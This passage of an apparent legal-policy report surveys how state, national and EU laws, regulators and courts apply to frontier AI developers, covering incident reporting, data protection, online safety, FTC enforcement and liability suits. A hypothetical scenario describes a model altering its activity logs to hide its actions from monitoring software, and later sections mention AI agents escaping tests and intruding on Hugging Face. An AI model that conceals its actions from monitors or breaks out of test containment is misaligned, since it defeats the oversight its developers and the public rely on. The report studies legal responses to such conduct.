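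Frontier developers with less revenue have only some of these duties. They must publish a basic report with each model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law without risking a civil penalty under it. New York's law has the same gap.

New York also requires a form of registration. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement naming its main owners and its contacts. It must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the new office's costs. A company that fails to file risks a further penalty of $1,000 a day.

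New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act lets New York's office make rules and consider further reporting requirements. California's office can make rules only to accept equivalent federal standards for incident reports, so New York can tighten its system much more easily.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports any material deviation from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The penalties in the table come from the engrossed bill, which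 also lets the state fine a large developer that skips its audit.

### One incident in three states

At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, the imaginary company's engineers find that the new model altered its activity logs while writing code for them. They have good reason to believe that it was hiding its actions from the company's monitoring software, and that this deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. All three states treat such deception as a "critical safety incident" if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

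The company has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to tell the New York office and, in Illinois, both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It has until 21 March to notify California. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, while the 72 hours in the other two states can run from a reasonable belief that it happened. If the engineers confirmed their suspicion only on 13 March, the company could argue that its California deadline was 28 March, but it would already have missed the deadlines in New York and Illinois. A sensible company would prepare one report by Thursday and send it to all three states.

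If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, every state requires the company to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's reporting duty might not apply, because the state's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If the company built the model in California and only its staff there use it, on Californian servers, the company could reasonably decide not to report to New York.

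Companies would not have to report many serious incidents in any of the three states. Theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it leads to death or injury, whereas the EU's code of practice requires a report within five days. If criminals used a model to break into a hospital and a patient died, the company would probably not have to report it to the states, because people directed the attack and the harm is far below the catastrophic level.

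The test escapes of July 2026 are a harder case. SB 53 was already in force, but stolen code is not an injury and presumably not a billion-dollar loss. If the models were above the compute threshold, coverage would depend on whether they deceived their developers in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The testing exception might not help the companies, since they designed the tests to measure hacking, not deception.

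### Holding developers to their own frameworks

None of the three states sets an acceptable level of risk. A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and as relying on transparency to ensure safety. The laws are enforceable because they penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework.

Suppose the imaginary company's framework promises that outside testers will examine every new model before employees use it for coding. If the company skips the testing, the attorney general has to prove only that it made the promise and broke it. The state doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt or persuade a judge that outside testing is necessary, which suits a state government with few AI specialists.

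As under the EU's code, a company can protect itself by promising little. California and Illinois require a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York therefore has a better basis for rejecting a vague framework. Companies may also weaken their frameworks later, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An attorney general could object if the justification was misleading, but would have trouble challenging an honestly explained decision to take more risk.

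Officials also have to find out about a breach. California protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. The Illinois bill has similar protections. New York's final law neither protects whistleblowers nor requires audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

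The Illinois audits should make breaches easier to find, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that they check a company's compliance with its own standards. An auditor could therefore approve a company that follows weak standards. An earlier version of SB 53 also required audits, but a California State Assembly committee wanted to give a "nascent" auditing industry time to grow, so the requirement would have started in 2030, two years later than in Illinois.

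The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.05 per cent of the imaginary company's revenue, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A lawsuit that makes its safety records public may harm the company more than the fine would.

Only California could have penalised anybody by December 2026, because the other two laws were not yet in force. Outsiders know little about how California is using its law, since incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first anonymised summary of these reports in 2027. New York has started preparing for its own law and had begun registering companies by November, according to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026).

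### The federal challenge

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. On 9 January, the department set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to contest state laws that conflict with the administration's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The Commerce Department identifies laws it considers too burdensome and refers them to the task force.

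The order cannot displace a state law by itself. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law (preemption), but an executive order only directs federal officials. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with the Airline Deregulation Act and the Clean Air Act, in which Congress restricted what states could regulate. Developers must obey a state law until the task force persuades a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute.

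A federal agency's rules can sometimes preempt state law, but only if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

In an early challenge to a state AI law, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. The developer xAI had filed the suit on 9 April 2026, two weeks before the department joined, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. The department argued that the law violated equal protection because it required companies to guard against unintended discrimination but allowed some discrimination to promote diversity. xAI also argued that the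 law restricted its speech and regulated conduct outside Colorado. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had repealed the law by mid-July, although a new federal proposal still mentioned it.

The equal protection argument would be of little use against SB 53, which does not deal with discrimination. xAI's other arguments are more relevant, since a developer could claim that a compulsory safety framework forces it to speak or that California is regulating work done elsewhere. New York's law is better protected against the second claim because it covers only models with a connection to the state.

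Congress could settle the matter with a statute. In June 2026 the White House was negotiating limits on state AI laws in return for support on child safety legislation, but the negotiators had not agreed on a text, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. The draft would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", which would probably suspend much of the three frontier laws. Senator Ed Markey has instead proposed a bill to stop federal agencies from spending money on the president's order.

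### One national rule or several state laws

No state makes a developer wait for approval of its frontier model, and New York and Illinois require only a filing and a payment. Trump's argument that companies could not operate if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states" therefore describes the frontier laws poorly. Their full duties begin at $500 million of revenue, so the executive order's concern for start-ups also fits them poorly. The three laws are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard.

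That similarity supports a better argument for federal legislation. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 per cent of the US AI market, so a developer can hardly avoid them. Illinois legislators have therefore imposed audits on companies that serve the whole country, although most Americans cannot vote in Illinois. The federal government also knows much more about weapons and foreign hackers than a state emergency office does.

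Supporters of state action can answer that Congress has not passed a comparable law, and that states can test ideas such as audits before Congress applies them nationally. If Congress banned state laws without imposing federal duties, developers would be free to drop their frameworks. The House draft is more defensible because it would replace the state duties with national ones, but its value would depend on whether the national duties were as strong as the state duties they suspended.

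### South Korea's national law

South Korea already has a single national rule, but it is much weaker. Its safety duties apply to systems that exceed 10²⁶ operations, use state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that when the law took effect in January 2026, the government believed no model in the world met these criteria.

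If the imaginary company's new model qualifies, the company must assess and reduce the model's risks and set up a system to manage them. Article 32(2) then requires it to submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025).

A foreign company without an office in South Korea may also have to appoint a representative there, regardless of its models' compute. The requirement applies if the company has at least 1 trillion won in total revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services or a million daily users in the country. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google met the test.

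The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, and fines it only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine of 30 million won is 0.003 per cent of the revenue at which a foreign company must appoint a local representative, so the fine alone would do little to deter companies of that size. The ministry can also issue suspension orders, which a developer would take more seriously. For at least the first year, the ministry is generally postponing investigations and fines, except after serious harm such as a death. Officials have said they may extend this period.

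## Using data protection and online safety law

European and British regulators also apply laws written for personal data and online content to AI models. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 data protection law, applies whenever an organisation collects, stores or uses information about identifiable people. This usually includes scraping web pages to train a model, so a data protection authority can step in during training, before most of the AI Act's duties for models begin.

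Each EU country has its own data protection authority, and they coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In September 2024 Ireland's authority, the Data Protection Commission, pointed out that the national authorities had no common position on AI models and asked the Board for an opinion. The Board replied three months later with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion addresses whether a trained model contains personal data, whether a company can rely on its "legitimate interest" to train and run one, and what follows if the training was unlawful. National authorities should take "utmost account" of the opinion but still decide each case themselves.

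### When a model contains personal data

The EDPB concluded that training can leave personal data "absorbed" in a model's weights, where someone may be able to recover it, even though the weights contain no readable list of names. A model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract data about people in the training set or that queries would produce such data, even by accident. The authority must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

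Some models fail this test by design, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it. For other models, the authority examines the developer's documentation, including how the developer limited personal data in the training set and how well the model resists known attacks. The test should be harder for open models to pass, because attackers can probe downloaded weights for as long as they like and the developer cannot filter the outputs. The imaginary American company's model would probably fail too, because a chatbot that can answer questions about a minor local politician is presumably reproducing personal data.

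### The legal basis for training

A company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. Developers can hardly ask everyone on the web for consent, so they tend to rely on legitimate interest, which involves a test with three steps:

1. The company's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
2. The company must need the data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way of achieving it.
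3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not override the company's interest. Their reasonable expectations matter here, and somebody who wrote on a public forum years ago may not even know that the post is still online.

A company that seems to fail the third step, the balancing test, can add safeguards beyond those the GDPR already requires. The EDPB suggests, for example, waiting between collecting data and training on it so that people can object, replacing real names with invented ones, or respecting robots.txt files, which signatories of the AI Act's code have already promised to do. In April 2026 an Irish commissioner said that the authority can review whether developers apply the balancing test correctly (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*).

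The opinion leaves aside perhaps the most awkward problem, which is sensitive data. With limited exceptions, the GDPR prohibits using such data, which includes information about health or religion. The EU's Court of Justice has held that if a company collects a dataset in bulk and cannot separate out the sensitive items, a single such item can bring the whole dataset under the prohibition. A dataset scraped from the web almost certainly contains sensitive items. The Board mentioned this ruling but expressly declined to analyse it, so a developer could pass all three steps above and still have trained its model unlawfully.

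The lawyers Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues wrote in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that companies welcomed the opinion's confirmation of legitimate interest but had hoped for more practical solutions.

### What follows if the training was unlawful

An authority that finds unlawful training can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to delete the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial deletion is impossible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, and losing a model could cost a frontier developer far more than a fine. The authority must first consider whether erasure would be proportionate, taking into account how serious the breach is, what is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would solve the problem.

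The effect on later use of the model depends on whether personal data remains in it and on who runs it.

| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| Personal data remains, and the developer runs the model | The authority decides case by case, and the unlawful training can count against the developer's legitimate interest in running it |
| Personal data remains, and another company runs the model | The authority considers whether that company properly checked how the developer had trained the model |
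| The developer makes the model anonymous first | The GDPR does not apply to the model itself, so the unlawful training does not affect its later use |

Before building its recruitment tool, the Spanish firm should therefore ask the American company where the training data came from. If an authority or court has already ruled against the model, the firm cannot claim that it didn't know. As the last row shows, a developer that trained a model unlawfully can keep using it if it removes the personal data, although proving that the data is gone would be difficult. The developer can still be fined for the training.

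### Italy's case against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating on its own initiative after press reports, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* dates the start of the case to 30 March. The Garante also imposed an emergency ban on ChatGPT.

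In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The authority accused OpenAI of training its models without a legal basis, giving people inadequate information about their data, failing to verify users' ages, not reporting the March 2023 breach, and ignoring an earlier order to run a campaign. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* calls this the only GDPR fine imposed on a generative AI launch.

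The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that OpenAI raised ten objections and the court based the annulment on only one, that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU when the investigation began, so any national authority could act. That changed on 15 February 2024, when the Irish authority recognised OpenAI Ireland, nine months before the Garante issued its fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before that date, and it sent only the continuing ones to the Irish authority.

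The court rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which all pending cases move to the new lead authority. If jurisdiction depended on whether an infringement was over, a court would have to examine the infringement before knowing which authority could investigate it.

That is logically sound, but the ruling also lets a company under investigation change its regulator by establishing itself in another country before the regulator issues its decision. ADVANT Nctm advises AI companies to treat the choice of country as "a strategic lever for risk management". The court never considered whether OpenAI's training was lawful, and the Irish authority can still take up the allegations.

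### Why national authorities reached different results

Italy differs from its neighbours more because of timing than because of any disagreement about AI. In 2023 several national authorities could act against OpenAI. Poland's, for example, opened an investigation that September after a privacy researcher complained, according to ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*. After Ireland recognised OpenAI's establishment, the authorities passed their files to the Irish regulator, except for Italy's Garante, which carried on.

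Authorities also choose different remedies. In October 2023 somebody complained to the Dutch authority about OpenAI. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took over the complaint and settled it in May 2025 (*Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022*, 2025). A settlement may satisfy the person who complained, but other people learn little from it about whether the company trained its models lawfully.

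The Irish authority has been firmer with X. After a dispute in the Irish courts, X agreed to stop training on Europeans' data, at least temporarily, according to heise's *Suspected GDPR violations*. The campaign group Noyb considered this too weak and filed complaints in nine EU countries. In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok, xAI's family of models.

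### When a chatbot counts as a search engine or platform

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates search engines and online platforms that spread users' content to the public. Those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU have extra duties under the European Commission's supervision. ChatGPT was difficult to classify because it writes answers instead of listing links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the Commission should look at what the service does. Under Article 3(j), a search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT can do that.

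The European Commission adopted this approach on 31 August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The fuller version of its announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that can answer questions partly by searching the web. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million users of the search function alone. No AI assistant had received this designation before, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*.

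The UK's Online Safety Act covers search services, services where users share content with one another, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, explained in February that the Act does not regulate chatbots outside all three categories.

| How the chatbot works | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| It searches the web | Search engine | Search service, if it searches more than one website or database |
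| It is built into a social network, where users share its output | Part of the platform or a "related system" | Covered, as content that users share |
| It talks to one person without searching | Unsettled | Not covered, unless it can generate pornography |

The imaginary American company could thus bring its chatbot under both laws by adding web search, without changing the model.

### What a systemic risk assessment requires

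OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the company must assess and mitigate the risks its service creates for minors, users' physical and mental health, fundamental rights, elections and public security, as well as the risk of spreading illegal content. Independent auditors must check this work. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

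It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover, since many conversations involve no search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the chat function may be a "related system", which Article 34 also covers. OpenAI could reply that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service. But even a narrow assessment would have to cover how the model selects, ranks and cites sources, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think it could extend to the training data.

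Approved outside researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study these risks. The group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Such access would be particularly useful if a company's own assessment left something out, as X's appears to have done.

### The investigations of X over Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok on X to undress and sexualise real people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of resulting child sexual abuse images at at least 23,000. Four regulators opened cases within six weeks.

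| Regulator | Law | Opened in 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | 12 January | X's protection of users from illegal content |
| European Commission | DSA | 26 January | X's assessment and mitigation of the risks of adding Grok |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Data protection law | 3 February | Use of personal data by X and xAI to develop and run Grok |
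| Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR | 17 February | Use of people's data in the sexualised images |

The European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed Grok's risks and whether it submitted a special risk report before adding features with a critical impact on those risks (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act is therefore one of the few existing laws that can require a company to assess an AI feature before release. It should also be easier to prove that a company didn't submit a report than that its assessment was poor.

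Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had no right to leave it out. If the Commission agrees, other platforms will find it harder to exclude their own AI tools from their reports. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026. It had fined X €120 million a year earlier, but that fine concerned advertising, access for researchers and the design of the site, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*.

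Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. It then demanded information and tested Grok with its own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert. On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a fault that had let unverified accounts see some age-restricted pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) lists the case as open, with no provisional finding. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to have the site blocked.

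### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In a 2023 white paper, the government instead asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest decisions. A regulator can act on these principles only where a statute gives it the power.

The Grok case exposed a gap in those powers. If somebody makes an illegal image with Grok and posts it on X, Ofcom can investigate X. But Ofcom said it could not investigate xAI over illegal images created in the standalone Grok service. It could only consider whether xAI used proper age checks for pornography. Ofcom is using the same power against Novi, which runs a companion chatbot, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*.

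Coordination between the regulators closed part of the gap. Ofcom and the ICO were in close contact, and the ICO announced its investigation on the same day that Ofcom explained the limits of its powers. Because xAI handles personal data, the ICO can examine how the company developed Grok and whether it built in adequate safeguards. This helps the people in the photographs, but it would not help against a danger that didn't involve personal data. The government has said it will look at how the law should treat chatbots.

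Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new AI rules when it has not vigorously enforced the ones it has. She has a good case regarding X, because the DSA already required X to manage these risks. The British experience shows why enforcing existing rules may not be enough for standalone tools. The AI Act's new ban on systems that generate such images applies whether or not the tool belongs to a platform.

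### How well these laws fit frontier models

Data protection law covers some situations that the AI Act may miss. If the AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026 copied personal data, data protection authorities could ask whether the companies had adequate security and reported the breach in time. They would not have to decide whether the models were on the market.

The GDPR is much less useful against dangerous capabilities. A protein model such as ESM3 can raise concerns about biological weapons without containing personal data, and a model trained on lawful data could still be excellent at hacking. An authority could in theory order a company to erase a dangerous model that it had trained unlawfully. But the authority would have to show that erasure was proportionate to the data protection breach, and the model's hacking ability would have little bearing on proportionality.

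The DSA comes a little closer, because OpenAI must assess risks to public security. The assessment might cover weapons instructions that ChatGPT finds on the web, and arguably those it writes without searching. But the duty still depends on the service and its number of users. A developer that used an equally capable model only internally, or sold access to a few businesses, would not have to do this assessment.

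## Using consumer protection and liability law

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR or the Digital Services Act, so American officials who want to act against an AI company often start with consumer protection law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, regardless of the technology involved. People who believe a model has harmed them can also sue its developer under liability law without waiting for a regulator.

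### Deception and unfairness

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* sets out the two ways the FTC can prove a violation of section 5 and the elements of each.

| Deception | Unfairness |
|---|---|
| The company made a representation, left something out or followed some practice | The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers |
| This was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably | Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury |
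| It was material, meaning likely to affect consumers' choices | Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury |

Suppose the imaginary American company promises on its product page that independent experts test every new model before release, then releases one that no outsider has tested. This is a simple deception case because the claim was explicit and false. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone was hurt. It presumes that explicit claims are material, though the company could reply that hardly anyone chooses a chatbot for its testing policy.

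The case would be much weaker if the company had only said that it "takes safety seriously", because nobody can prove that false.

The FTC can bring an unfairness claim even if a company made no promise. It has used such claims to argue that companies owe their customers reasonable data security, and most of those cases ended in settlements that required specific practices and outside audits. The Institute for Law & AI's memo suggests a similar campaign for AI safety. Courts have only partly accepted the security theory. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order against the medical laboratory LabMD because the order demanded a "reasonable" security programme without saying what the company had to do. An order to follow "best practices" in AI safety would have the same flaw, so the FTC would have to name the tests it wanted.

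Another difficulty in the test escapes of July 2026 is that the direct victim, Hugging Face, was a company, so the FTC would need evidence that the intrusion injured consumers or was likely to. It would need this evidence even though Hugging Face could not reasonably have avoided the intrusion and better containment would have cost OpenAI little compared with the harm.

### From a demand for documents to an order

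The FTC has two main ways to compel information. A civil investigative demand, often called a subpoena, requires documents, written answers or testimony for an investigation of possible violations. A section 6(b) order requires a company to file a special report for a study, even if nobody suspects the company of a violation.

In January 2024 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. In September 2025 it used the same power to study companion chatbots, and asked what companies had done to evaluate their safety for children and teenagers. The order covers monitoring for harm before and after deployment. Since section 6(b) does not require a sale, the FTC could presumably put similar questions to frontier developers about unreleased models, but it could not use the answers alone to stop a release.

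If investigators find a violation, the company usually agrees to a consent order, which typically lasts 20 years. The imaginary company's order might forbid false claims about testing and require regular outside audits. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed its main way of winning refunds in court. If the company breaks the order, however, it risks civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

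Some settlements have gone further and required companies to delete models. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had built from the pictures of users it had allegedly misled. Deletion suits a company that obtained its data unlawfully better than it suits the imaginary company, which obtained its data lawfully and could correct its false promise by having the model tested.

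### Federal policy and the October subpoenas

Most of the FTC's AI cases concern false advertising. *Sayyed Comments FTC AI Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) cites DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado as recent examples. Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98 per cent accurate, but it was 53 per cent accurate in tests on general text. Other cases have little to do with AI beyond the branding. The January 2026 suit against JustAnswer, whose chatbot leads customers to a question-and-answer service, is about hidden subscription charges, according to KIOS's *FTC accuses AI search engine of 'rampant consumer deception'* (2026).

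The Trump administration has kept the FTC's AI advertising cases but narrowed its other AI enforcement. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the FTC to review its investigations and past orders for theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose software could produce thousands of realistic customer reviews. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the agency will still pursue companies that lie about what their AI can do, but is less interested in what customers might do with it.

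That retreat matters for frontier models. The original complaint against Rytr relied on the idea that a company can violate section 5 by giving others the means to deceive. The Institute for Law & AI had listed the same idea as a way to apply section 5 to a developer whose model criminals foreseeably misuse.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a new use of deception law. Under its draft policy statement, a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts a model's outputs for undisclosed ideological aims, because consumers expect accuracy. The FTC (2026) named Colorado's AI law as one that appears to force such distortion, and the commissioners approved the draft 2–0. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that this departs from earlier cases, which concerned companies' claims about their products. According to SAN's *FTC takes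 aim at AI bias*, the draft would not stop developers from imposing limits to prevent cyberattacks, so ordinary safety refusals should be lawful.

Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The difficulty is real, because a court would struggle to decide how objective a reasonable consumer expects a chatbot to be, whereas anyone can test whether a detector is 98 per cent accurate.

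The agency has since turned to safety. On 30 September it confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies that had reportedly been under way for months, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also reportedly plans to question top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

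The request for marketing material suggests a deception theory, in which investigators compare what the companies told customers with their own incident records. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has gone further, suggesting that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in security tests hack somebody. By early October the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

### State attorneys general

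State consumer laws resemble section 5 of the FTC Act, but many let the attorney general seek penalties for a first violation. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to the leading AI companies demanding better testing and safeguards for chatbots, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, in the first state lawsuit against the company. In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA* describes the second demand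 as outside safety review before release and reports that the motion cites the Hugging Face intrusion.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable users to serious risks, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the complaints mention dangerous medical advice and encouragement of violence and suicide. The states also claim that OpenAI created a public nuisance. States have used this old doctrine, which concerns harm to the community as a whole, against opioid makers with mixed results.

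Besides penalties, these states have asked the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). If a judge agreed, OpenAI would be subject to something close to a licensing system under a general consumer statute.

The states will probably have more success with their narrower demands. Courts normally fit an injunction to the violation, and a ban on self-improving models has little connection to misleading parents about a chatbot. A judge would also have to decide what "aligned" means, which researchers have not settled. An order to correct the advertising or add age checks avoids both problems. *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* (Hindustan Times) reports that OpenAI says it prefers industry-wide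 policies. That is a fair objection to Florida's request for outside review, since a competitor could keep releasing untested models.

### What an injured person has to prove

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it by acting unreasonably, and caused the injury through that breach. Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's behaviour. A plaintiff can argue that the design was defective, often by showing that a safer alternative was feasible, or that the company failed to warn about a danger. Under strict liability, a company can be held liable even if it took reasonable care.

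*Raine v. OpenAI* includes both kinds of claim. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT was defective, lacked adequate warnings and gave their son suicide instructions. According to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI answered that his misuse of the service caused or contributed to his death, and that he had broken its terms, which forbid asking for advice on self-harm. OpenAI also pointed to suicidal thoughts that he had reported having since he was 11.

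The terms-of-service argument is the weaker one. A manufacturer generally has to guard against misuse it can foresee, and a company that forbids a particular use has evidently foreseen it. Causation is a more serious obstacle for the parents, who must show that the chatbot substantially contributed to the death. A jury may find it hard to separate the chatbot's influence from others in the teenager's life. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

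Later plaintiffs have relied on alleged facts that counter the causation defence. In October 2026 the group Tech Justice Law (2026) helped file three suits against OpenAI, one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His family says that he had no history of mental illness, that ChatGPT knew his age, and that he asked it about ending his life 23 days before he died, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If the family proves this, it can argue that OpenAI could have warned his parents and that a warning would have been useful. The other two suits concern alleged AI-induced psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

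### Whether a model's output is a product or speech

Strict liability applies to products, and American courts have usually refused to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who fell seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The judges contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot can be compared to the book because it conveys ideas, or to the charts because people use it as a tool.

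*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the leading decision on this question. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become attached to a chatbot modelled on a television character. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

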